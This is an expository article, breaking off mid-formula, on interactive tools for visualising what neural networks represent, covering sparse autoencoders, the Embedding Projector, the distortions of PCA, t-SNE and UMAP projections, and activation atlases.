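# Interactive visual tools for exploring what neural networks represent

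## What the tools display and why it is hard to read

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, and there is no record of what each number is for. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every value it computes, but there are billions of them, and a single value usually means little to a person. Interactive visual tools, which often run in a web browser, turn these values into maps, graphs, lists and pictures that users can search, filter and enlarge. Researchers use them to find out what a network has learned to tell apart, and developers use them to look for the sources of its mistakes.

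### Activations, layers and channels

Each layer of a neural network takes numbers from earlier layers and computes new ones. An activation is the number that one unit in a layer outputs for a given input. The pattern of activations across a layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer.

Several of the tools use the image classifier InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, as their test case. It takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and assigns it to one of 1,000 categories (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014, *Going Deeper with Convolutions*). A layer near the middle, which users of the tools call mixed4c, outputs a block of numbers measuring 14 by 14 by 512. The first two dimensions form a coarse grid over the image, and each of the grid's 196 positions corresponds to one of 196 overlapping patches. The third dimension corresponds to the layer's 512 filters, small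 pattern detectors that the network applies in the same way at every position. The 196 outputs of a single filter make up a channel. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes a channel from a neuron, which is one filter at one position. Tools often treat the whole channel as one unit, since a filter for fur should respond to fur anywhere in the image. The 512 numbers at one position also form a vector, or ordered list, that describes one patch.

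One image therefore produces 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 activations at this layer. The training set holds about 1.2 million images, which gives

1,200,000 images × 196 positions × 512 channels ≈ 120 billion activations.

A person reading one number per second would need about 3,800 years to read this one layer, and the network has many. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) reduced the quantity by taking one million images and keeping a single random position from each, which still left 512 million numbers.

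Language models pose the same problem with text in place of patches. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at each layer. Gemma-2-2b, a small model with openly available weights, has 26 layers and represents each token by 2,304 numbers in its residual stream, the pathway that carries information between layers. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, built a tool on this model with example texts drawn from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each. Those passages contain about 4.7 million tokens, which produce 10.9 billion activations at one layer and 283 billion across all 26. The numbers for a given word also change with the words before it, so looking the word up once is not enough.

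A large quantity of numbers is harder to interpret when the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. In older kinds of high-dimensional data, a column might hold a gene's expression level or a person's age, but Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) point out in *Embedding Projector* that the individual axes of a network's vectors typically have no such meaning. Some units respond to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity, and a single concept may depend on many units. Carter and colleagues compare units to letters. The alphabet is enough to write English, but a reader learns far more about what the language can express from its common words.

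Many tools work with embeddings, which are vectors that stand for items such as words, images or texts. The designer of a network hopes that similar items will have vectors that lie close together. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has made an embedding of songs for a recommendation service. The engineer would want to see "Whole Lotta Love" among the nearest neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven", and would worry if "Let It Go" appeared there.

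### Projections and sparse autoencoders

A projection displays high-dimensional vectors as points in two or three dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and uses the top two or three as axes. If each vector has 512 numbers, each screen coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of them. UMAP and t-SNE instead move the points around until vectors that were close neighbours in the original space tend to sit near each other, and the resulting axes have no meaning. All of these methods must lose information, and the user cannot see the resulting errors in the picture. On a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, whereas in 512 dimensions 513 points can, so no flat layout can reproduce every distance.

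A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tackles the meaning of the units instead of their arrangement. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to study. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, work through an example with a model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. At the layer they chose, the model represents each token by 768 activations. Their SAE converts these into 6,144 values, of which only 8 may be active for any one token, and then tries to rebuild the original 768 from those 8. In the notation of Li and colleagues, with *x* for the activations, *z* for the longer list and *x̂* for the reconstruction:

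$$z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here *f* is a function that leaves most entries of *z* at zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* to minimize the gap between *x* and *x̂*. Some SAEs limit the number of active entries, as in this example, and others add a penalty that grows with the size of *z*. Each of the 6,144 hidden units is a feature with its own column in *W*<sub>dec</sub>. That column is a direction in activation space, so the reconstruction is an offset plus a weighted sum of eight directions.

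Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing a person can name. Kerrigan and colleagues found a feature that activates on sports statistics, another on discussion of hostages and another on two Nintendo consoles. Someone who studies a single token now has 8 active numbers to interpret instead of 768. But the total number of units has grown from 768 to 6,144, and they have no labels. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active units, which does not require a feature to match a human concept, and some features in the same SAE had no clear interpretation. Any display of the features also omits whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

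### What users want to find out

Before building the Embedding Projector, a viewer that draws embeddings as clouds of points, Smilkov and colleagues informally interviewed engineers and researchers at Google and looked at how people there used existing tools. Three tasks came up consistently. Many people wanted to inspect the nearest neighbours of a point, as with the songs, because sensible neighbours gave them some reason to trust the system. Several wanted to see the global structure, meaning whether the points form large clusters and how those clusters lie relative to one another. Researchers also wanted to find meaningful directions. For instance, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction that roughly corresponds to "female", and moving in that direction from other words may carry a similar meaning. The interviews took place inside one organisation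 and the paper gives no counts, so they are better evidence that these needs exist than of how common each one is.

Later tools took on two more tasks. One is to summarise how a network handles a whole class of images. A developer may care less about one photograph of a tench, a yellow-brown fish, than about what the network generally responds to when it recognises tench. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) combines activations over many images to find the important channels, then combines the influences between those channels to find how they connect. The other task is to find which feature, if any, corresponds to an idea the user has in mind. Li and colleagues work with a separate SAE of 16,384 features for each of 26 layers, which gives about 426,000 candidates. The query may also be unclear, since someone who types "interest" could mean a rate on a loan, a hobby or attention.

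These tasks call for different displays. A program can compute an exact list of neighbours from the full vectors, but a user's impression of global structure depends on a projection. Finding a feature for a concept depends on how well the features are described.

### Overview, filter, details

Most of the tools follow a pattern that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman described in *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The user starts with a view of the entire collection, zooms in on the part of interest, filters out irrelevant items and then selects single items to see their details. Shneiderman wanted the display to respond to a filter in under a tenth of a second, and suggested that browsing details becomes easy once a few dozen items remain. He based the advice on his experience of rediscovering the same principle in project after project,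 and called it only a starting point.

Work on SAE features has often gone in the opposite order, starting with the details. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which a researcher picks a feature, collects the texts that activate it most strongly, and has a language model propose a meaning. This works well for checking a specific hypothesis, but it helps little with questions about the whole collection, such as which families of concepts dominate it or which features are rare and isolated. Researchers who start with the details mainly find what they already thought to look for.

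When users start from an overview, they have no reason to zoom in on anything it leaves out. Roberts (2007), in *State of the Art*, a survey of displays with several linked windows, notes that designers have to simplify and aggregate the data to fit it into one view, and that this is hard to do with large datasets without biasing the picture.

The windows in such displays are coordinated views, which show the same data and update when the user selects something in any one of them. The basic operation is brushing, where the user marks some items in one window and the program highlights the same items in the others. *ActiVis* (2017) describes a tool for large industrial models that pairs a table of how individual neurons respond to a chosen input with a projection that summarises the activations of many inputs. The projection adds context to the table, which keeps values that the projection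 discards. The number of views can be a drawback, and ConceptViz has six. Roberts warns that users can easily get swamped when each change opens another window, that replacing the old window loses the history of the analysis, and that layering new results over old ones can make the display incomprehensible.

Users can also easily mistake a match between linked views for confirmation of a pattern. If a group of points stands out in a map and the linked list shows that they have similar activations, the two views match because a program drew both from the same numbers. Stronger evidence requires testing new inputs, or changing the network's activations and seeing the expected effect.

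### Insights and how to judge them

Designers commonly say that their tools produce insights. In *What Exactly is an Insight?*, Battle and Ottley (2023) reviewed 41 papers on visualisation and found four kinds of definition for the term: any observation that a user voices, a statistical fact about the data, a hypothesis that further analysis could test, and a link between the data and what the user already knows. A narrow definition is useful for judging a tool: an insight is a checkable claim about the model or its data that a user forms with the tool. "This channel responds to both baseballs and sharks' teeth" is an insight in this sense even if it turns out to be false, but "This region is fascinating" is not, because it can't be checked.

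The more charts a person looks through, the more likely it is that one shows a striking pattern by chance. In an experiment by Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), reported in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, over 60% of participants' insights were false. Sarma and colleagues (2024) note that this figure comes from a synthetic dataset and from participants who were asked for any reliable observations, and that another study, which set specific tasks, put the share of wrong answers at about 20%. Both studies concerned general data analysis, so neither rate carries over directly to neural networks, but the same problem arises there. If none of the 6,144 features in the news classifier had any real connection with a certain error, and an analyst tested each one at the customary 5% level, about 307 of them would still appear to be connected.

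An evaluation of a tool can separately test whether people like it, whether they interpret what it shows correctly, and whether those interpretations lead to useful changes. Kerrigan and colleagues tested whether people liked their tool, SAEfarer. Five doctoral students used it and gave it an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which corresponds to "Good", though some of them doubted the quality of the underlying SAE. The tool also ranks features by how often the model errs on the texts that activate them. Its designers caution that this ranking shows correlation, not cause, so a user could find it clear and pleasant and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

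Checking whether a reading of the display is correct requires a test outside it. In their atlas of InceptionV1, a map made up of synthetic pictures, Carter and colleagues noticed a picture that seemed to combine the red stitching of a baseball with the white teeth and pink inner mouth of a shark. If the network used one detector for both, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should push the classification towards "great white shark". A small baseball did this, but a larger one made the network classify the image as "baseball". They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 images. The patches switched the classification to the intended class in about 2 of 5 cases, or about 1 in 2 when they could choose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come merely from covering the original object. This is decent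 evidence that some readings of the atlas were right, but weaker evidence that the atlas works as a tool for others, since its own designers made the readings, on one network, and they report that not every comparison of classes yields such a patch.

A correct reading also doesn't settle whether the tool is useful. The baseball test revealed a confusion in the network but did not fix it. Carter and colleagues themselves judged atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve their models, partly because nobody can learn much by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks.

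## Point-cloud viewers and the distortions of projection

The Embedding Projector displays a collection of vectors as a cloud of points, which the user can rotate, search and filter. *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, 2016) announced its public release in December 2016, both as part of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and as a standalone web page. Many later tools add pictures, graphs or written descriptions to the same kind of projection, and they have the same errors.

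### Using the Embedding Projector

The user starts by uploading a text file of vectors or opening a checkpoint, a saved copy of a TensorFlow model's parameters. In TensorFlow's tutorial *Visualizing Data using the Embedding Projector in TensorBoard*, the vectors come from the embedding layer of a model that classifies film reviews. The user can choose which columns of the data label and colour the points in a panel on the left.

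Next, the user picks a projection onto two or three dimensions. For PCA, the program computes the top ten components and the user selects two or three of them from menus, which allows 45 two-dimensional views and 120 three-dimensional ones. For t-SNE, the user's browser computes the layout. A custom option builds an axis from two text searches.

The point cloud appears in the centre, where the user can drag to rotate it and zoom in on regions. Depth is hard to judge on a flat screen, so the program enlarges nearer points, fades distant ones and starts by slowly rotating the cloud. If the items are images, such as handwritten digits, the program can show thumbnails instead of dots.

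When the user clicks a point, a panel on the right lists its nearest neighbours in the original space with their distances, and the program highlights them in the cloud. If the highlighted points are scattered across the screen, the projection has failed to keep those neighbours together. The user can also select a group, by clicking a point, searching for a label or dragging a sphere around a region, and press a button to isolate it. Running PCA or t-SNE again on the isolated points often shows more than zooming does, because PCA, for example, then finds directions that describe differences within the group rather than variation across the whole collection. The user can save the view as a bookmark, a small file that includes the computed t-SNE coordinates, and colleagues can step through a series of bookmarks.

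The interviews behind the tool support its choice of tasks but do not show that it serves them well. Smilkov and colleagues recommend PCA for global structure, t-SNE for both neighbours and global structure, and custom axes for directions, but they do not report measuring how well users did with any of them. Later research mostly contradicts their recommendation of t-SNE for global structure.

The Projector's source code is now a plugin in TensorBoard, the browser dashboard that comes with TensorFlow, according to *Big Picture Group*, the web page of the Google team that built the tool. Google has since merged the team into another group and no longer maintains the page. TensorFlow's tutorial was still online in May 2026, so people can still use the Projector. But neither the tutorial nor the state of the team's page shows whether anyone is maintaining or developing the plugin.

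### Custom axes

To build a custom axis, the user types two searches. The program finds the items whose labels match each one, averages their vectors to get two centroids, and uses the difference between the centroids as the axis. If the searches return the sets *A* and *B*, then

$$c_A = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} x_i, \qquad a = c_B - c_A, \qquad \text{position of } x = \frac{a \cdot x}{\lVert a \rVert}.$$

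Suppose each item has three numbers and the centroids of two groups are (2, 0, 2) and (2, 4, 2). Their difference is (0, 4, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives the axis (0, 1, 0). The point (5, 3, 1) falls at 5 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 on this axis. The centroids fall at 0 and 4, so the point lies closer to the second centroid. The point (−90, 3, 40) also falls at 3, because only the second number affects the position on this axis.

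Smilkov and colleagues tried a custom axis on about 35,000 common email phrases and found a surprisingly regular relationship between those ending in a full stop and those ending in an exclamation mark. A custom axis is easier to interpret than a t-SNE layout because every position on it comes from one fixed formula. But it reflects every average difference between the two groups. If the phrases with exclamation marks are also shorter and more cheerful, a position on the axis may depend on length or mood as much as punctuation.

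The axis also separates the two groups by construction, even when they do not differ. If twenty vectors of random noise, each with 1,000 numbers, are split at random into two groups of ten, the groups will typically lie about 14 standard deviations apart on the axis between their centroids. New noise vectors would fall in the middle, whichever group they were assigned to. To test whether an axis has a meaning, a user should therefore build it from some of the matching items and check where the others fall.

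### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP choose a layout

PCA looks for the flat view that loses the least. If *x<sub>i</sub>* are the vectors, shifted so that their average is zero, and the two columns of *W* are perpendicular directions of length 1, PCA chooses the *W* that minimizes

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - W W^{\top} x_i \rVert^2,$$

and draws each item at *y<sub>i</sub>* = *W*<sup>⊤</sup>*x<sub>i</sub>*. This is the same as keeping as much of the variance as two directions can hold. A projection of this kind can shrink the distance between two points but never stretch it. If two points are far apart on the screen they really are at least that far apart, whereas points that overlap may be far apart along a direction that the view leaves out.

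How much a PCA view leaves out depends on the data. In the review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, the first two components held about 49% of the variance in preprocessed measurements of single cells, but only 6.6% in the 768-number vectors that a language model had produced from 485,900 paragraphs of Wikipedia text. The text vectors are closer to what users of the Embedding Projector look at.

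t-SNE works with similarities between neighbours instead. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the full procedure. For each point *i*, the program converts the distances to all other points into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

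A close neighbour gets a large share and a distant point gets almost nothing. The user sets a number called the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours should count, and the program adjusts the width *σ<sub>i</sub>* separately for each point until about that many do. It then averages the two directions, *P<sub>ij</sub>* = (*p*<sub>j|i</sub> + *p*<sub>i|j</sub>)/2*n* for *n* points, and computes a matching similarity from the positions on the screen:

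$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

From some starting layout, the program moves the points in small steps to reduce

$$\sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}.$$

The sum weights each pair by *P<sub>ij</sub>*, so placing two strong neighbours far apart adds a large penalty. When *P<sub>ij</sub>* is close to zero, the sum is almost the same whether the original points were fairly far apart or extremely far apart.

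UMAP starts by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and giving every link a weight *v<sub>ij</sub>* between 0 and 1. The distance on the screen determines a second weight *w<sub>ij</sub>*, which is near 1 for points that touch and near 0 for distant ones. In its published form, the method minimizes the cross-entropy between the two:

$$-\sum_{i<j}\big[v_{ij}\log w_{ij} + (1 - v_{ij})\log(1 - w_{ij})\big].$$

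The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. De Bodt and colleagues explain that both t-SNE and UMAP balance attraction against repulsion, and that UMAP's stronger attraction makes its clusters more compact. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated the larger topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out subtopics such as individual countries. UMAP plots therefore look tidier partly because of the method, and their tidiness is not in itself evidence of tidier data.

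### Which readings the layouts support

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, used earlier benchmarks and user studies to work out which method suits which task. They concluded that t-SNE and UMAP are better for identifying things, such as a point's neighbours or the members of a cluster, while PCA is better for judging amounts, such as the distance between two clusters. The table applies this conclusion to the readings people make most often.

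| Reading | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Which items are neighbours | Weaker, since distant items can overlap | Better suited, with errors |
| Whether separate clusters exist | Weaker, since clusters can overlap | Better suited, but some visible clusters are false |
| How well separated clusters are | Better suited | Unreliable, often exaggerated |
| How large or dense a cluster is | Better suited | Unreliable |
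| How far apart clusters are | Better suited | Unreliable |

The formulas explain most of the "unreliable" entries for t-SNE. Suppose two clusters are far apart and identical, except that one is twice as spread out. t-SNE doubles *σ<sub>i</sub>* for the points in the wider cluster, which gives the same similarities, so the two clusters tend to appear about the same size. Once the clusters are so far apart that the similarities between them are close to zero, moving them ten times further apart barely changes those similarities.

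A PCA view with 6.6% of the variance is also a poor basis for judging distances, even if PCA is better suited to the task than some other methods. When de Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, t-SNE kept the most nearest neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce every distance at once, best preserved distances. Yet on the Wikipedia text, both PCA and multidimensional scaling produced blurry clouds with no useful structure. The original distances were nearly all alike, so reproducing them faithfully revealed little.

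### What t-SNE can hide or exaggerate

Bergam and colleagues proved that nobody can tell from a t-SNE plot how strongly the original data cluster. Their argument is that adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance shrinks the numerator and every term in the denominator of *p*<sub>j|i</sub> by the same factor, so *p*<sub>j|i</sub> does not change. One can picture this as giving each item an extra dimension of its own, which adds the same amount to its squared distance from every other item.

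Suppose all distances within two groups are 2 and all distances between them are 8. A standard measure of clustering, the silhouette score, compares a point's average distance *a* to its own group with its average distance *b* to the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)} = \frac{8 - 2}{8} = 0.75.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the clusters are hardly separated. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance turns a distance of 2 into 100.02 and a distance of 8 into 100.32, and the score drops to 0.003. The t-SNE layouts stay the same at every perplexity. Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells. Its clusters were far weaker than the original's, but its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable. UMAP also produced a similar picture from the impostor, but moved the clusters around.

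This weakness can also affect real data, because random noise in many dimensions adds a roughly equal amount to every squared distance. Ignoring that extra distance can be an advantage, since it helps reveal real groups when the extra distance is noise. Other researchers have proved that sufficiently well-separated clusters in the data appear as clusters in t-SNE. So when a t-SNE plot shows two groups, there may well be a difference between them, but the width of the gap does not indicate how large that difference is.

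Real clusters can also disappear from a plot. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two overlapping random distributions in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE displayed as two clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters vanished, because the way distances behave in so many dimensions made that point the nearest neighbour of most of the rest. PCA still showed both clusters. In a test on 2,225 BBC news articles, which a language model had converted into vectors, adding 220 such points halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Because they chose the added points to do damage, these tests don't measure how often clusters disappear in ordinary data.

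The findings on outliers conflict. Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for spotting outliers, largely because participants in a user study did best with them. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE absorbs remote points into the main clusters. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. Part of the conflict may come from different definitions of "outlier", since Jeon and colleagues include deciding whether a point belongs to a cluster, while Bergam and colleagues mean a point far from all the others. For such distant points, the proof and the fraud example are more persuasive than the general rating, so a developer looking for unusual inputs should not rely on t-SNE alone.

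Similar problems appear in displays of language-model features. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called *SAE Semantic Explorer*, in which three features relate to music albums. Two of them are nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP view distorts how close they are. This is a single example, and the paper does not measure how common such cases are.

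### How analysts misread projections

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools that include projections. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. The researchers counted a use as misuse if the method did not suit the task, such as using t-SNE to judge distances between clusters. Papers mostly used a suitable method for tasks that suit t-SNE and UMAP, but did so far less often for tasks that need global structure. UMAP had the highest ratio of misuse to use. PCA and multidimensional scaling were also misused in around half of the papers that used them. About 44% of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

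The review measures how often researchers risk error by using an unsuitable method, but an analyst can use one and still reach the right conclusion. Where a paper didn't state its task, the reviewers inferred it from case studies, and their initial agreement was moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62). The papers also came from visual analytics, where t-SNE is especially popular. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found that PCA is used much more widely than t-SNE or UMAP in biology, chemistry, physics and business. It also found that researchers frequently use projections to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations.

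*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), a review of tools for machine learning, found t-SNE and similar projections in 16 papers, or 30.8% of its sample. Only two papers seemed to acknowledge the limitations of such projections, both to explain why they had avoided them.

Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners, whose answers suggest some of the reasons. Eight had tuned the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a clear or attractive picture with well-separated groups, and four of the 12 did not understand what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less familiar method. The sample is too small to establish how common these habits are, but the tuning is worrying even if it is rare. t-SNE and UMAP already tend to exaggerate clusters, and someone who keeps the run with the cleanest clusters selects for that error.

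Despite these distortions, De Bodt and colleagues, most of whom develop or study these methods, argue that projections can reveal things nobody thought to look for. For example, they noticed clusters of retracted papers in a map of research abstracts. They treat such plots as a source of hypotheses to test separately, and advise against using a two-dimensional layout to support definitive claims about the data.

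### How far the safeguards help

The impostor dataset is a demanding test for the usual safeguards, because its plot looks convincing and its clusters are almost absent.

A list of neighbours from the original space protects against errors in the layout around one point, such as the one involving the two music-album features, but it can't establish that the clusters are real. Increasing every squared distance equally doesn't change the order of the neighbours, so the list for the impostor would contain the same names. The Embedding Projector also shows the distances, which would reveal the impostor to a user who checked them, because the tenth neighbour would be hardly further away than the first, and a random item hardly further than the tenth. The list also always contains some items, even for a point with no close neighbours.

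Repeated runs of t-SNE or UMAP can produce different layouts from different starting positions, so a cluster that appears in only one run in five deserves little trust. Changing the perplexity, or the number of neighbours in UMAP, shows which patterns depend on the settings. But agreement between runs is weak evidence that a pattern is real, because every run on the impostor dataset could reproduce the same strong clusters, at any perplexity. Starting each run from the same PCA layout also makes the runs agree more, without removing the distortions they share. Reopening a saved bookmark in the Embedding Projector doesn't count as a repeated run, because the file contains the old coordinates.

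Rerunning t-SNE without a random tenth of the items shows whether a pattern depends on a few of them. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) extends this leave-one-out idea into a map of where the layout would place any possible input. Researchers can search this map for breaks, where a tiny change to an input moves its point far across the screen.

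Distortion measures quantify these errors. For PCA, the usual measure is the share of the variance that the view retains. For t-SNE and UMAP, a common measure is the fraction of each point's nearest neighbours that the layout preserves. If four of an item's ten true neighbours are among its ten nearest on the screen, the fraction is 0.4. For the Wikipedia paragraphs, a score of 0.4 would be thousands of times better than a random layout's, yet most of the neighbours on the screen would still be wrong. De Bodt and colleagues point out that the best score a dataset allows is usually unknown, so a measure can rank layouts without showing that any of them is good enough. An average also hides local failures, so some tools colour each point by its own error.

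These measures don't detect the impostor either. Its neighbour order is the same as the original's, so the fraction of preserved neighbours is identical, and a correlation computed on squared distances doesn't change. Even a good interface may not help. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020) built *t-viSNE*, a tool for checking t-SNE layouts that covers most of the known difficulties, and reported promising results from a user study. However, they left for future work how clusters that arise from random input might mislead users.

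A viewer can also show relationships between points without forcing all of them onto a plane. Yan and colleagues add a ball mapper graph next to their UMAP view. The program picks some of the points as centres and draws a ball of fixed radius around each, until the balls cover every point. Each ball becomes a node, and a link joins two nodes if their balls share a point. For points at 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 9 on a number line, a radius of 1 and centres at 0, 1.6 and 9 give two linked nodes and one separate node. With a radius of 0.5, all five points become separate nodes.

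On one set of concepts in a language model, UMAP showed two large clusters in the middle layers, but the graph showed many smaller ones. The graph's links depend on the original distances, so distortion in the layout can't create or remove them, although the choice of radius can, as the example shows. One of the tool's two arrangements places each node at the average UMAP position of its points, which reintroduces UMAP's distorted distances even though the links remain correct.

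The most direct check on a cluster is to measure its separation in the original space. A silhouette score close to zero there would show that the apparent cluster is not well separated. If the user picked the groups by looking at the plot, the test also needs new data, for the same reason that a custom axis does. The user can fix a rule for membership, such as which of two centroids is closer in the original space, and then collect inputs that were not used to make the layout. If those inputs also fall into two groups with a clear gap between them, the cluster is unlikely to be an artefact of t-SNE or UMAP.

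## Displaying millions of points at once

A plain scatterplot of projected items becomes hard to read long before it reaches a million dots. A square view 1,600 pixels wide has 2.56 million pixels, so if each dot covers nine of them, about 284,000 dots would fill it even if none overlapped. In practice, dots pile up in clusters much sooner. Once a region is solid colour, a user can't tell whether it holds five dots per pixel or fifty, a problem called overplotting. Where dots of different colours overlap, the drawing order also changes the picture, even if the dots are half transparent. A blue dot over a red one gives half blue and a quarter red, and the reverse order swaps those proportions.

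Drawing also gets slow because the program must redraw every point with each pan or zoom. In *Embedding Atlas*, Ren, Hohman and colleagues (2025) describe a viewer they built at Apple. They left general plotting libraries such as Vega-Lite and Plotly out of their comparison because these already struggle with a few thousand points.

Even a fast and uncluttered plot needs labels, because users can't tell what a dot represents until they point at it. Ren, Hohman and Moritz (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Clustering Embedding Projections*, note that a dataset can contain thousands of clusters, too many to label by hand. They consider overplotting negligible in tools that let users zoom, pan and filter. Zooming separates the dots in a region, but users must first pick that region out of a crowded overview.

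### Averaging the cells of a grid

The activation atlas of InceptionV1, the source of the baseball and shark picture, replaces the dots with a grid of pictures. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues projected a million activation vectors with UMAP and laid a grid over the result. For each cell, they averaged the original vectors (512 numbers each at layer mixed4c) rather than their positions on the screen.

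They then made a feature visualisation of each average, which is an artificial image that a program adjusts step by step until the network responds to it in the desired way. If *v* is the cell's average and *h* is the vector of activations that the artificial image produces, the program tries to maximize

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert)^{n}} = (h \cdot v)\cos^{n}\theta,$$

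where *θ* is the angle between the two vectors. The product *h* · *v* alone can be large for an image that excites the network strongly in a rather different direction. The cosine penalizes this. With *n* = 2, an image at 60 degrees to the average scores a quarter as much as a perfectly aligned image with the same product.

The map of mixed4c has animal heads at the top left. Below them are fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which blends into beaches and water. Different kinds of text are on the other side, with people above them. Carter and colleagues could trace a path from water over beach to rocky cliffs, but they warn that a smooth path in the projection may not be smooth in the original space.

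Each cell also has a label, the image category that it most supports. To find it, the program estimates how much each activation vector contributes to the network's score for each category *c*:

$$\text{contribution to } c = h \cdot \nabla_h\,\text{score}_c.$$

The program estimates the contribution to a category's score by multiplying each activation by the rate at which the score would rise if that activation increased, and adding up the results. It then averages these contributions over the cell and displays the top category. At the layer mixed4d, a group of cells with pictures of windows strongly supports "fireboat" but supports "streetcar" even more, so someone who reads only the top label would miss the group's role in recognising fireboats. In early layers, the contributions are so small that the labels are fairly arbitrary.

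Averaging can hide a rare group. Suppose a cell contains 100 activations and only two channels matter, the first for fur and the second for printed text. Ninety-seven activations are (4, 0), pure fur, and three are (0, 4), pure text. The table shows the average for the whole cell and for its four quarters.

| Area | Contents | Average (fur, text) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cell | 97 fur, 3 text | (3.88, 0.12) |
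| Top left quarter | 40 fur | (4, 0) |
| Top right quarter | 32 fur | (4, 0) |
| Bottom left quarter | 23 fur | (4, 0) |
| Bottom right quarter | 2 fur, 3 text | (1.6, 2.4) |

The average for the whole cell points less than two degrees away from pure fur, so its picture would show fur and no text. With the finer grid, text dominates one of the four pictures, but only because the three text activations happen to fall in the same quarter of the cell. If they were in three different quarters, the fur activations around each one would outweigh it in the average.

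Averages can also show things that aren't there. If half of the activations in a cell were fur and half were text, the average would be (2, 2), and the picture would mix fur with lettering even though no patch contained both. A picture that combines two things may mean that the network uses one detector for both, or only that two kinds of patch landed in the same cell. The baseball test was valuable partly because it helped distinguish these two cases.

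Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the wrong cell size can hide important features, and some of their displays use finer cells as the user zooms in. They also tried replacing the grid with standard clustering methods, including k-means, which groups vectors around a chosen number of centres in the original space. Clustering should separate unlike activations more reliably, but they found the resulting pictures subjectively worse and harder to interpret. A grid also makes it easy to zoom without things jumping around.

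The atlas samples one random position per image, so it loses some rare groups before any averaging. An object that fills one of 196 positions in one in every 1,000 images would appear only about five times in a million samples. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 samples were often enough, which is plausible for common things like fur and water, but with that many samples this object would probably not appear at all. A rare group that gets its own cell may still be easy to overlook, because the atlas can draw cells with fewer activations smaller.

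### Keywords for every zoom level

Contour plots are another way to summarise a crowded map, with lines drawn around the dense areas. *WIZMAP* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) cites an earlier user study in which people found small regions hard to explore with contours alone and wanted more context. The paper's browser tool, WizMap, therefore adds keywords and individual points on top of the contours. It works with any two-dimensional projection.

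To draw the contours, the program places a smooth bump on every point and adds the bumps up. For *n* points at screen positions *y<sub>i</sub>*, the density at a position *y* is

$$\hat{f}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_b(y - y_i),$$

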